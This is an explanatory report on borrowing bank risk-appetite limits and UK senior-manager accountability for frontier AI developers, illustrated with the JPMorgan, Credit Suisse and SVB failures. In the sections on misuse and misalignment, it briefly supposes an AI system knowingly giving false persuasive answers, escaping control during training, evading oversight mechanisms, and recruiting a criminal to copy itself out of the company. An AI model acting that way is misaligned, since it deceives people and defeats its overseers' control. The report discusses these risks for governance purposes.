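# Could frontier AI developers state quantified risk appetites with named accountable executives?

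## What are risk appetite, risk limits and personal accountability?

Risk appetite is the amount and type of risk that an organisation's board says it is willing to take to pursue its aims. Banks put theirs in writing, divide it into numerical limits for each part of the business, and discuss breaches with their supervisors. The United Kingdom's Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR) also requires banks to name the senior manager who answers to the regulators for each main area. Both practices took their present form after the financial crisis of 2007–09.

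A few companies now build AI systems that could kill many people if they went wrong or were misused. These companies publish policies on how they intend to prevent this. This report examines a proposal, borrowed from banking, that each company state as a number how much catastrophic risk it accepts and name the executive accountable for keeping within it.

### Risk, appetite, capacity and limit

In safety work, risk means the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this sense, which the safety standard ISO/IEC Guide 51 applies to harm to people, with the broader one in the general management standard ISO 31000, where risk is any effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, good or bad. The narrower sense is the useful one for catastrophes. Benefits are considered later, when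 somebody decides how much risk they justify.

Suppose a firm has ten delivery vans and, without precautions, each has a 2% chance a year of a crash that puts someone in hospital. If the vans crash independently, the firm has a roughly 18% chance of at least one such crash in a year, which is its inherent risk. The owners then fit speed limiters and insist on rest breaks, which halves the risk for each van. The firm's residual risk, the risk that remains after these safeguards, is just under 10%.

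The owners cannot deliver parcels without some risk of a crash, so they decide what risk they will accept. They accept scraped bumpers and a small chance of a serious injury, but they will not carry explosives at any price. These decisions set their risk appetite, which covers kinds of risk as well as amounts. Their risk capacity is the most risk the firm could bear before it fails or breaks its legal obligations. Perhaps three written-off vans in one year would bankrupt it. The Financial Stability Board's *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013), guidance from the international body that coordinates financial regulators, places appetite inside capacity, so that a firm never sets out to take more risk than it could survive.

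A risk limit turns the appetite into a bound that the firm must not exceed. The owners might require the chance of a hospital crash to stay below 10% a year for the fleet, or about 1% for each van. Banks similarly divide their total risk appetite among business lines and categories of risk.

The firm can't measure the probability of harm directly, though, so it needs things it can count. A key risk indicator is a measurable quantity that tracks the risk and triggers action at a set value, such as the share of deliveries made after dark. A key control indicator shows how well a safeguard works, such as the share of vans that pass a monthly test of brakes and lights. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) joins the two in an if-then rule. For the delivery firm, if night deliveries exceed a fifth of the total, then all ten vans must pass the test,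 or the night work stops. Once the owners have set the risk limit and the amount of night work, those two choices determine how good the brakes must be. An owner who wants more night work under the same limit has to pay for better brakes. Campos and colleagues add that AI developers have less room to adjust, because few safeguards exist against the most consequential risks. A developer can mostly vary only how capable a system it builds.

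Two more terms matter for catastrophes. Marginal risk is the risk one firm adds to the danger that already exists, such as the extra crashes its vans cause on roads that were never safe. Tail risk is the risk of rare outcomes far worse than the usual ones, such as a van hitting a full school bus. Averages hide tail risk, because a one-in-ten chance of losing £10,000 and a one-in-a-million chance of losing £1 billion both have an expected loss of £1,000, yet the van firm could easily absorb the first loss and could not survive the second. This is one reason why regulators who set limits on deaths usually state several pairs of likelihood and severity, a pattern that *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) found in its survey of other industries.

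Koessler and her colleagues use "risk threshold", and Campos and colleagues use "risk tolerance", for what this report calls a risk limit. The Financial Stability Board warns that authors use the terms with slightly different meanings.

The van firm also shows a weakness in the analogy with banks. Its capacity concerns the firm's own survival, while its crash limit protects other people on the road. A bank's appetite statement mostly covers the bank's own earnings, capital and liquidity, even though the public suffers when these run out. A catastrophe caused by an AI system would fall almost entirely on people outside the company, so the size of the loss the company could absorb is a poor guide to how much of this risk it should take.

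### Frontier developers and the decisions that carry the risk

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose AI model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer is one whose group also had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known companies at this frontier.

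The same statute defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a developer's work with such a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition sets numerical thresholds for severity but not for likelihood, so a developer can comply with it without knowing whether a 1% chance of such an incident is too high.

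Most of the risk depends on a few large decisions, which Koessler and colleagues call "go/no-go" decisions. One is whether to release a model. Another is whether to start a large training run, because an AI system could escape its developers' control during training, as Campos and colleagues point out, whereas an aircraft endangers nobody until it flies. Between training and release, a company may use the model on its own code and research, possibly long before any customer sees it. The California statute also covers this internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the mechanisms meant to oversee it. A limit that applied only to release would miss much of the risk.

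Whoever makes such a decision accepts some risk, even if no one writes it down. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a company that releases a system and so accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that someone malicious acquires a biological weapon with the system's help.

The harm can come from misuse or misalignment. In misuse, a person deliberately uses the system to do damage, as when a hacker has it help attack a power grid. In misalignment, the system pursues aims or behaves in ways its developers did not intend. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in the Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, narrow this to cases where the system in some sense knows that it is acting against the developer's intent, such as when it gives a confident, persuasive answer that it knows to be false. The two can also occur together. For example, a misaligned system might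 recruit a criminal to help copy it out of the company's computers.

Misuse is easier to quantify than misalignment. Criminals attacked computer networks long before AI, so an analyst can start from the existing rate of attacks and estimate what a new model adds. A system that escapes human control would be a new danger, with no earlier rate to start from. Misalignment that leads to irreversible harm is therefore the hardest case for a quantified risk appetite, and also the one where a company could not correct its limit afterwards.

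### Capability thresholds and risk limits

Developers' own policies mostly rely on capability thresholds, which take the form "the model can do X". Once tests show that a model can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, for instance, the company must have stronger safeguards in place before it goes ahead. A risk limit has the form "the chance of Y stays below Z". In US aviation, for example, failures that would stop a plane from flying on and landing safely must occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying by a single plane.

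A capability threshold is like a rule about top speed at the van firm. Top speed affects the danger and is easy to measure, but the number of people who get hurt also depends on the roads, the drivers and the pedestrians. Similarly, two models with identical test scores pose different risks if one company sells access only to vetted laboratories and another lets anyone download its model. The risk also depends on how many people want to do harm, how skilled they are, and how strong society's defences are.

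Campos and colleagues show how a capability threshold and a risk limit could fit together, using an example they label as fictional. If a model solves 60% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of cybersecurity exercises, the developer must secure it to a specified level to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. The test score is the capability threshold and the 1% is the risk limit. A risk model connects them by describing how an attack would unfold and estimating the probability of each step. The example depends on the quality of that model, and Campos and colleagues concede that such links remain hard to establish.

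A capability threshold is much easier to test than a risk limit, but without a limit nobody can tell whether the threshold is in the right place. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that a developer without an explicit limit still has an implicit one in its choice of safeguards, where outsiders can neither examine it nor notice when it loosens. Koessler and colleagues add that once a company has built a model, it has every incentive to find the risk acceptable, and that a limit set beforehand makes this harder. They recommend that companies state risk limits and use them to help set capability thresholds, but for now base decisions mainly on the thresholds, because risk estimates are still too unreliable.

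### Why regulators began to name individuals

The financial crisis of 2007–09 forced the British government to rescue several banks, at a cash cost that peaked at £133 billion, or more than £2,000 for every person in the country. Scandals followed, including the rigging of Libor, a benchmark interest rate, for which British and American regulators fined Barclays, RBS and UBS more than £1.6 billion, according to Financier Worldwide's *Parliamentary Commission calls for sweeping changes to UK banking*. Shareholders bear such fines, and the people who had run the banks mostly escaped punishment. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards' *Changing banking for good* (2013) explained why. Senior bankers pleaded ignorance or pointed to collective decisions, and regulators rarely got through what the Commission called an "accountability firewall". An earlier scheme for approving individuals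 gave an impression of control but assigned no one meaningful responsibilities. The Commission proposed assigning every key responsibility in a bank to one senior person, who would keep it even after delegating the work or taking the decision in committee. The Bank of England accepted the principle, quoting the Commission: "responsibility that is too thinly diffused can be too readily disowned". The SM&CR grew out of these proposals.

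In the scheme that Campos and colleagues propose for AI companies, a risk owner is a senior manager who makes the decisions about a particular risk and is responsible for it. A chief risk officer runs the risk management process and challenges those decisions, but owns none of the risks. At the van firm, the risk owner would be the operations manager who sends drivers out at night, not the safety adviser who objects. Hiring a chief risk officer therefore does not, by itself, give a company a named person who answers for the decision to release a model.

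### Three questions in one

Whether AI developers could state quantified risk appetites with named accountable executives is really three questions, and the answers may differ.

A developer's board could easily put a number on the risk it will accept, such as a yearly chance of catastrophe from its models below one in 100,000. For the number to mean anything, the board would also have to decide which harms count, over what period, whether the number covers all the risk or only what the developer adds, and what benefits justify taking that much risk. Developers have hardly begun to do this. Stelling and colleagues scored the published policies of twelve developers and found that all were below 25% on defining a risk limit, often because they relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

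A risk limit constrains a company only if the risk can be measured well enough for an honest estimate to exceed the limit. The van firm can estimate its risk from insurers' records of thousands of similar vans. AI catastrophes are harder to estimate because there are few past incidents to learn from, nobody understands well how the systems work or why they fail, and the worst outcomes may be ones no analyst has thought of. Koessler and colleagues also warn that a limit gives companies a motive to produce low estimates, which is easy to do when there is little evidence.

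Personal accountability does not depend entirely on risk appetite or risk limits. Under the SM&CR, regulators ask whether a manager took the steps reasonably expected of someone in that post, and they can ask this even about risks that nobody has managed to quantify. An AI company could therefore name an accountable executive without setting a number, or publish a number without dismissing anyone for exceeding it. However, regulators fine or ban bankers after a failure, when there is still a banking system to protect. If the harm is irreversible, the penalty helps only if the prospect of it changes the executive's decisions beforehand.

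## How do banks turn a risk appetite into limits, and do the limits hold?

A bank's senior managers draft its risk appetite statement and its board approves it. Under the Financial Stability Board's principles, the statement should set a maximum for each important risk, fit the business plan and the pay scheme, and allow for both normal conditions and a crisis. Some boards only "note" a statement that managers have already approved, but boards that approve it themselves tend to understand it better. Supervisors should look in the minutes for signs that directors examined the statement before approving it.

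Banks state their appetite for risks to earnings, capital and liquidity (the cash a bank can raise quickly) in numbers, but mostly use words for damage to reputation, mistreatment of customers and money laundering. For example, a bank might declare "zero appetite" for money laundering. This is an instruction to staff never to accept the risk in exchange for profit, not a prediction, since a bank with millions of customers will almost certainly handle some criminal money. The Financial Stability Board wants even these risks to have some measurable boundary, so the bank might also count its overdue customer checks.

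### From a capital ratio to a trading limit

Suppose a bank has £100bn of risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans and investments count for more. A loan to a struggling airline, for example, adds more to the total than an equal loan to the government. The bank also has £14bn of capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything, so its capital ratio is 14%.

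The board decides that the ratio must stay at 12% or more even after a severe recession. It may look at rivals' floors and the legal minimum, though the Financial Stability Board warns against simply copying either. A 12% floor means the bank can lose up to £2bn in the recession. Managers divide this sum among three businesses and then estimate what each would lose.

| Business | Limit on recession losses | Projected loss |
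|---|---|---|
| Lending | £1.1bn | £0.80bn |
| Trading | £0.5bn | £0.45bn |
| Treasury, which invests spare cash | £0.4bn | £0.20bn |
| Whole bank | £2.0bn | £1.45bn |

The trading desk holds £1.5bn of shares, which the managers assume would fall by 30%. Losses of £1.45bn across the bank would leave a ratio of 12.55%, just above the 12.5% amber trigger that the bank set to warn managers before the ratio reaches the floor. The Financial Stability Board expects managers to act on exposures "close to" a limit, though it does not prescribe amber triggers.

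Now the traders buy another £500m of shares. Their projected loss rises to £600m, £100m over the desk's limit. The bank's projected ratio falls to 12.4%, below the amber trigger but above the floor. The head of trading must promptly tell the chief risk officer, whose staff monitor the desk independently. If the breach threatens the bank's overall appetite, the chief risk officer must tell the chief executive and the board. The chief executive must also have a policy for notifying the supervisor of serious breaches. Internal auditors later check whether everyone who should have been told about the breach was told.

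The traders can sell the extra shares or ask for £100m of treasury's unused limit. The principles allow the transfer if senior managers approve and the bank as a whole stays within its appetite. Raising a limit is therefore sometimes a reasonable response to a breach, but outsiders can't easily tell when it is an excuse.

The calculation also depends on what the analyst assumes about risk-weighted assets. In a recession borrowers become more likely to default, so the same loans add more to that total. If risk-weighted assets grow to £105bn, the original £1.45bn of losses would leave a ratio of 11.95%, below the floor, even without the extra shares. If the analyst assumes no such growth, the same loans and losses leave the bank within its appetite.

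### JPMorgan's "London Whale", 2012

JPMorgan's chief investment office managed the bank's own investments. Its traders in London built a huge portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The bank lost $6 billion on them, according to the news service MLex (2013). One of the office's limits used value at risk (VaR), the loss a portfolio should exceed only rarely, such as on one trading day in twenty.

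Traders, risk staff and senior managers at JPMorgan all received routine reports of limit breaches. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) says the breaches were "largely ignored or ended by raising the relevant risk limit" (the report is reprinted in part in Naked Capitalism's *Senate "Whale" Report Reveals JP Morgan as a Lying, Scheming Rogue Trader*, 2013). Staff also criticized the risk measures. Analysts concluded that the VaR model overstated the risk, and the bank adopted a new one that showed less.

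A model can overstate risk, and the analysts may have believed that this one did. Naked Capitalism, a blog hostile to the big banks, calls the change part of a cover-up. The office had a motive, because it was trying to shrink its risk-weighted assets, according to Risk.net's *JP Morgan manipulated VAR and CRM models at London whale unit*. In the example above, cutting risk-weighted assets from £100bn to £90bn would lift the capital ratio from 14% to 15.6% with no new capital. The timing is also suspicious, because staff concluded that the model was too cautious while the portfolio was over its limits.

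### Credit Suisse and Archegos, 2021

Archegos Capital Management invested the fortune of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager. Credit Suisse sold it swaps, contracts under which the bank paid Archegos any gains on a set of shares and Archegos paid the bank any losses. If the shares fell and Archegos could not pay, the bank would bear the loss. The bank's main protection was margin, a deposit Archegos paid in advance. In 2019 Credit Suisse agreed to cut the standard margin on new swaps from an average of about 20% to 7.5%.

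Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), which the law firm Paul, Weiss prepared for a committee of the bank's directors, describes two limits on the bank's exposure to Archegos, both of which were exceeded. The first was a $20 million cap on potential exposure, an estimate of the most the bank could lose if the client defaulted, leaving out the worst 5% of cases. Potential exposure was nearly $530 million by August 2020. The second limit allowed a loss of $250 million in a simulated market crash, and in July 2020 the simulation showed a loss of $828 million.

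Staff had some reason to doubt the first figure, because the bank had changed how it calculated potential exposure that January and they distrusted the results for every client. They had less excuse for changing the scenario behind the second figure. The business side persuaded the risk department to replace "Severe Equity Crash" with a milder scenario called "Bad Week". Even under that scenario, Archegos was at nearly twice its limit. In December, as part of a wider reorganisation, the bank moved the swaps to another subsidiary, and Archegos immediately exceeded that subsidiary's larger allowance of $800 million. Early in 2021 the credit department lowered Archegos's credit rating and at the same time recommended raising its exposure limit to $50 million, although the bank's guidance allowed only $10 million for a client with that rating. It also doubled the crash limit to $500 million.

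Many people at Credit Suisse knew about the problem with Archegos. A credit analyst warned his supervisor that the unit managing the risk was short of experienced staff and run by a former salesman. A committee under the investment bank's chief risk officer and chief operating officer discussed Archegos in September 2020, set no deadline, and did not return to it for almost six months. Credit Suisse had created this committee after losing $214 million on another fund that had far exceeded its limits. Yet the head of the investment bank and the group's chief risk officer recalled first hearing of Archegos on 24 March 2021, two days before the bank declared it in default. According to Fortune (2021), the chief executive, Thomas Gottstein, told reporters that he too had learned of the problem only at the last moment.

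The business side feared losing the client. When the credit department suggested asking for another $1 billion of margin, the business replied that this was "pretty much asking them to move their business". Engineers then calculated that the rules already in force for Archegos's other trades would require $3 billion more. The head of the unit, the former salesman, had a softer proposal of about $1.3 billion drawn up, and Archegos ignored it. Between 11 and 19 March the bank paid Archegos $2.4 billion of margin above the required minimum.

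Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion, more than six times the loss in the July simulation. Part of the gap arose because Archegos's holdings at the bank more than doubled between September and March. The investigators wrote that the risks "were identified and were conspicuous", and they found no fraud and no missing controls.

### Silicon Valley Bank, 2023

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) took deposits mainly from technology companies and put much of the money into long-term fixed-rate bonds. These bonds lose value when market rates rise. For example, a ten-year bond that pays 1% a year is worth about 9% less once new bonds pay 2%.

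SVB tracked this danger with a measure called economic value of equity, the present value of its assets minus that of its liabilities. It set inner and outer limits on how far a sudden change in interest rates could reduce this value. The bank had breached its limits on and off since 2017, according to the *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's review of the failure.

The board's risk appetite statement did not include this measure. Its only interest rate measure was the effect on income if rates fell gradually by one percentage point over a year, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*. The board had therefore quantified only the risk of falling rates, but the bank failed after rates rose. Managers reported breaches of the omitted measure to the board's risk committee, but the Federal Reserve found no evidence that the full board knew about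 them.

In April 2022 SVB lowered its measured risk, without selling any bonds, by assuming that customers would leave their deposits for longer. Low-interest deposits become more valuable to a bank when market rates rise, because borrowing elsewhere would cost more. The longer SVB assumed the deposits would stay, the more this gain offset the losses on its bonds. The bank was also removing hedges that would have protected it against rising rates. As rates continued to rise, it broke the limits again.

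The same thing happened with liquidity. In August 2022 the bank's own stress test showed that it would be $18 billion short of cash after 30 days of heavy withdrawals. In October the bank revised two assumptions, which lowered its estimated need by about $13 billion. The Federal Reserve could not establish what the managers intended, but considered this an inappropriate way to get back within limits.

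Staying within its limits might not have saved SVB, however. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March 2023, and the bank expected to lose another $100 billion the next day, together about 85% of its deposits. The stress test had assumed that a large part of any withdrawals would come only after the first month. SVB also looked healthy on its capital ratio, the measure in the worked example. The ratio was 12% at the end of 2022, against 10% for other large banks, according to the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*. Accounting rules let SVB value most of its bonds at what it had paid for them, so the ratio did not reflect their fall in value.

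Outsiders could then no longer see the better measure, economic value of equity. Bloomberg Law found that SVB left it out of its last annual report, published 14 days before the bank collapsed, and gave no explanation.

### Do stronger risk departments reduce losses?

Three failures can't show how often limits work, because investigators write long reports about disasters but not about the bad trades that limits stop. Statistical studies of many banks avoid this problem, although the two main ones examine risk departments rather than the limits themselves.

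Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 large American banking groups. They built an index of how powerful each group's risk function was, using facts such as whether it had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was among the five best-paid executives, and how often the board's risk committee met. They measured tail risk by the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days each year, which was 4.7% across the sample. A bank one standard deviation higher on the index, roughly the distance from an average bank to one in the top sixth, had 5.4% less tail risk, so the average fall would be about 4.4% instead of 4.7%. When they compared each bank with itself over time, the difference was 13.2%, which would make the fall about 4.1%. Banks with a higher index before the financial crisis also had fewer bad loans and higher profits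 during it.

A cautious bank may both take less risk and pay its chief risk officer well, without the pay causing the lower risk. Comparing each bank with itself over time removes lasting differences in caution between banks, but not changes in caution within a bank. After a bad year, for example, a bank may become more cautious, cutting its risks and promoting its risk officer at the same time. Ellul and Yerramilli concluded from further tests that such changes could not explain the whole result, though they describe the two explanations as very hard to separate.

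The US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 allowed a cleaner test. It required listed banks with at least $10 billion of assets to have a risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer too. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared banks that the law forced to change with banks that already complied, and banks just above each size threshold with banks just below it. Neither the committee nor the officer reduced risk, and one comparison gave weak evidence that appointing a chief risk officer increased it.

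These findings are compatible because the law required banks to create a post, while the index mostly measured how much power its holder had. By Ellul and Yerramilli's broad definition, every bank in their sample had a chief risk officer by 2008, yet some did far worse than others in the crisis. An AI company that appoints a chief risk officer to satisfy a rule can therefore expect little from the appointment alone. There is better evidence that a powerful chief risk officer helps, but it is less clear that the officer's power causes the better results.

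### What helps a limit hold

An advantage of limits on trading losses is that banks can check them against new results every day. Suppose a bank reports a loss that it expects to exceed on one trading day in a hundred. In a year of 250 trading days, it should exceed that figure two or three times. If it does so fifteen times, anyone with the daily results can see that the bank's model is wrong.

Researchers have used such counts to detect banks understating their risks, though frequent data did not stop the practice. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2016) found that after a bank's capital fell, its losses exceeded its own reported risk levels substantially more often in the next quarter. The problem was worst when the whole financial system was under strain. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova found that banks with little capital tend to choose less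 conservative modelling methods, which is a likely cause of the understatement.

SVB's assumption about its depositors had no such check. Most of the deposits were recent, and no large bank had ever lost deposits so fast. Regulators have given up on banks' own models of rare operational losses, such as giant frauds, for which data are similarly scarce. An AI developer's estimate of the chance of catastrophe is much more like these cases than a trading desk's daily figures.

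Limits are also more likely to hold if whoever takes the risk bears the loss. Credit Suisse had to cut its dividend and raise new capital after Archegos, according to BloombergQuint's *Credit Suisse Claws Back Pay as It Faults Staff for Archegos*. The prospect of such losses gave the bank a strong reason to enforce its limits, but the unit that dealt with Archegos had a more immediate interest in keeping the client. At SVB, senior managers' pay depended on short-term profits and share returns and included no measure of risk. Much of the eventual loss, an estimated $16.1 billion, fell on the fund that insures American deposits, according to the Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). An AI developer would have even less incentive to enforce limits on catastrophic risk, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people outside the company.

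A supervisor can make up for weak incentives if it acts on what it sees. Federal Reserve examiners could read SVB's internal documents and had evidence of the breaches in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but they continued to rate the bank's handling of interest rate risk as satisfactory. When SVB failed, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve blamed a slow, consensus-driven culture in which supervisors kept gathering evidence. They spent more than seven months preparing an enforcement action, and the bank collapsed before they delivered it.

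At all three banks the measurements showed the danger in time, but the debate over how to respond gave those who wanted to continue a chance to raise the limit, soften the test or ask for another month. Credit Suisse later moved all its hedge fund clients to margin that adjusts with the riskiness of their portfolios, according to BloombergQuint. That leaves less to negotiate after a breach. An AI developer could similarly decide in advance to stop a training run if a test result crosses a set value, and require someone outside the project to approve any restart.

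## How does the UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime assign responsibility?

Two of Credit Suisse's most senior executives recalled first hearing of Archegos when it was about to default. Not knowing about a risk is a weaker defence under the SM&CR, because regulators can ask what a manager did to prevent a breach in their area.

### From the Commission to March 2016

The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards wanted to go further. Under its proposal, if a bank broke the rules, the senior person responsible for that part of the business would be guilty of misconduct unless they could show that they had taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Parliament enacted this reversed burden of proof in the Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013, and the regime was due to start for banks on 7 March 2016.

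In October 2015 the government announced that it would drop the reversal of the burden of proof. It planned to extend the regime to nearly all financial firms, including tens of thousands of small ones, and thought the reversal disproportionate for them. Some lawyers also doubted that it was compatible with the right to a fair trial. The regime started on time without it, and in May 2016 a "duty of responsibility" took its place. Managers must still take reasonable steps, but the regulator now has to prove that they did not.

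The change matters most when evidence is missing. If a manager says she warned a colleague by telephone but nobody kept a note, the missing record now weakens the regulator's case, whereas under the 2013 version it would have weakened her defence.

Two regulators run the regime. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the safety and soundness of banks and insurers. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how firms treat customers and behave in markets. Parliament later extended the regime to insurers and then to most other firms that the FCA regulates.

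### How a bank divides up responsibility

A bank needs a regulator's approval before it appoints someone to a senior management function, such as chief executive, chief finance officer, chief risk officer or head of internal audit. The regulator decides whether the candidate is "fit and proper", which covers honesty, competence and financial soundness. In the financial year 2024–25 the PRA approved 1,130 applications and the FCA 5,264, according to HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2025).

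The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Strengthening individual accountability in banking* (2026) sets out the rules on who holds these posts. The same person cannot be both chief executive and chair of the board. The chief risk officer must be independent of the business, although a small bank may give the job to another senior person who has no conflict of interest. The head of a division also needs approval if the division has at least £10 billion of assets and brings in more than a fifth of the bank's revenue.

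Only the most senior person in an area can hold the function. If the head of the equities desk reports to the head of wholesale banking, the bank must put forward the head of wholesale banking. This makes it harder for a bank to name a junior employee who would take the blame for decisions they had no power to make.

Whether someone needs approval also depends more on their power than on their job title or location. An executive at a foreign parent company who directly decides how the British bank runs its business will probably need approval, even if they live in New York. So will a major shareholder who directs the bank's executives day to day, even without a seat on the board.

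The regulators also publish a list of prescribed responsibilities, 30 from the PRA and two from the FCA, covering subjects such as capital, liquidity, stress tests and the plan for rescuing the bank in a crisis. Some apply only to certain kinds of firm, and a bank with assets of £250 million or less has nine to allocate. The bank must assign every responsibility that applies to it, however difficult, to a senior manager, normally the one whose job is most closely related.

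Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities listing what they answer for, and the bank must send the regulator a new version when the list changes significantly. The bank also has a responsibilities map, which shows who holds each responsibility across the whole bank and who reports to whom. Supervisors can use the map to look for gaps before anything goes wrong.

Banks sometimes appoint two people to one job, which could bring back the collective decisions that the Commission complained about, so the PRA holds each of them accountable for the whole job. Suppose wholesale banking has two equal co-heads, one concentrating on shares and the other on bonds. If a breach occurs on the shares side, the regulator can ask both what they did to prevent it, though it may expect less of the one who concentrates on bonds. The exception is the chief operations function, which a bank may split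 among up to three people, for example by making one responsible for technology and another for internal operations.

Non-executive directors, who oversee the bank but do not manage it, have narrower duties. The PRA says, for example, that it might consider sanctioning the chair of a risk committee that has never advised the board on the bank's risk appetite. The sanction would be for failing to do the work, so a chair whose committee had examined the appetite properly and recommended a number that later proved too high would be in a much stronger position.

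### Rules for other staff

Some employees below the senior managers, such as traders and financial advisers, could still do significant harm to customers or to the firm. The firm itself must check every year that each of them is fit and proper, and issue a certificate. According to HM Treasury, about 139,000 people held certificates in June 2025, covering some 262,000 functions because many people do more than one.

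Conduct rules apply even more widely, to nearly everyone except staff such as cleaners and caterers. Employees must act with integrity, take due care, and be open with regulators. Senior managers must also take reasonable steps to keep their part of the business under effective control, delegate only to suitable people and oversee their work, and tell regulators anything the regulators would reasonably expect to know. Under this last rule, a senior manager may be at fault for not disclosing a problem even if no one has asked about it.

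Regulatory references deal with people who leave one firm under suspicion of misconduct and join another. Before hiring someone for a senior or certified post, a firm must ask for references covering the past six years. If a former employer later discovers serious misconduct from that period, it must correct the reference it gave.

### What the regulator must prove

To sanction someone under the duty of responsibility, the regulator must establish four things:

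1. The person was a senior manager at the time.
2. The firm broke a regulatory requirement.
3. The person was responsible for managing the activity in which the breach happened.
4. The person did not take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent the breach or stop it continuing.

The regulator must prove each point to the civil standard, meaning that it is more likely true than not. The statement of responsibilities helps prove the third point, though the regulator can also look at who ran the activity in practice.

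Most of the argument is about whether the manager took reasonable steps. Under their guidance, the regulators compare what the manager did with what a competent person in the same job could have done, given what the manager knew or should have known at the time. Relevant steps include reviewing the area on taking it over, setting clear procedures, reading reports critically, following up problems and getting expert advice. The regulators commit not to judge with hindsight. Emails, minutes and handover notes can therefore be decisive evidence. This gives managers a reason to keep good records, but also a less useful incentive to write them with a future investigator in mind.

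Besides enforcing the duty of responsibility, a regulator can act against someone who personally broke a conduct rule or was knowingly involved in the firm's breach, and it can ban a person it no longer considers fit and proper.

### An invented case

In the earlier example, a bank's traders broke their £500 million limit on projected recession losses by buying more shares. Suppose this happens in February, and Helen Marsh, the head of trading, is an approved senior manager who reports to the chief executive. She should tell the chief risk officer about the breach. Instead she asks her deputy to sell enough shares to get back under the limit, and he waits for a better price. Risk staff send her a weekly report showing the breach, but they assume she has already told the chief risk officer. In June the market falls by 40% and the desk loses £800 million on its £2 billion of shares.

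Investigators must first show that the bank broke a regulatory requirement. Exceeding an internal limit or losing money does not break the law, but the PRA requires banks to have effective risk management systems. The investigators conclude that this bank's system failed because a known breach of its limit went unreported for four months. Without a legal requirement of this kind, the duty of responsibility could not apply, and the same problem would arise if an AI developer exceeded a risk limit it had set voluntarily.

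The investigators then use the responsibilities map to identify two senior managers to question. Marsh is accountable for trading, and the chief risk officer is accountable for the staff who saw the breach and did not report it. The conduct rules also apply to the deputy, who holds a certificate but is not a senior manager.

Marsh says that she delegated the sale to an experienced deputy and that nobody could have predicted a 40% fall. Delegating was reasonable, but about sixteen weekly reports then showed her that he had not made the sale. The size of the fall does not help her either, because the regulator's complaint is about a breach that she could see in February. Most of the loss had nothing to do with her misconduct, because a desk exactly at its limit would have held about £1.67 billion of shares and lost about £670 million.

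The chief risk officer has a better defence. He had written a clear rule for reporting breaches and tested it the previous autumn, and an internal audit had confirmed that it worked. The regulator may well decide that these steps were reasonable, even though they failed.

Marsh could face a public reprimand, a fine, or restrictions on the jobs she may hold, up to a ban. For a fine of this type, the FCA starts with 0% to 40% of the person's annual income, depending on how serious the misconduct was. If Marsh earned £900,000 and the FCA set the share at 20%, her fine would be £180,000, or £126,000 with the usual 30% discount for settling early. The bank is not allowed to pay it for her. She can challenge the decision in the Upper Tribunal, a court that considers the evidence afresh.

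If Marsh had reported the breach on the first day, and senior managers had agreed to lend her desk £100 million of treasury's unused limit, the desk could still have lost the same £800 million, but the regulator would have had no case against her. Under the regime, the regulator judges how managers took a decision and what they did to control the risk, so there may be nobody to punish when an approved risk turns out badly.

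### The criminal offence

The 2013 Act also made it a crime for a senior manager of a bank, building society or major investment firm to take or agree to a decision that causes the institution to fail, or not to take available steps to stop it. The manager must have known at the time that the decision might cause the failure, and their conduct must have fallen "far below" what could reasonably be expected. The maximum sentence is seven years in prison and an unlimited fine.

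No prosecution for this offence is publicly known. One reason is that few British banks have failed since it took effect in March 2016. The best-known case is Silicon Valley Bank's UK arm, which got into trouble because its American parent collapsed, and which the Bank of England sold to HSBC for £1 in 2023. A prosecutor would also have to prove every element beyond reasonable doubt, including that one decision caused the failure. Banks usually fail after many decisions by many people, combined with a market change that none of them controlled. The offence could not apply in Marsh's case because her bank survived.

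### Similar regimes abroad

According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's July 2025 consultation paper, *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)*, several countries have copied the British approach. They have mostly copied the idea of naming people in advance, and differ in how they enforce it.

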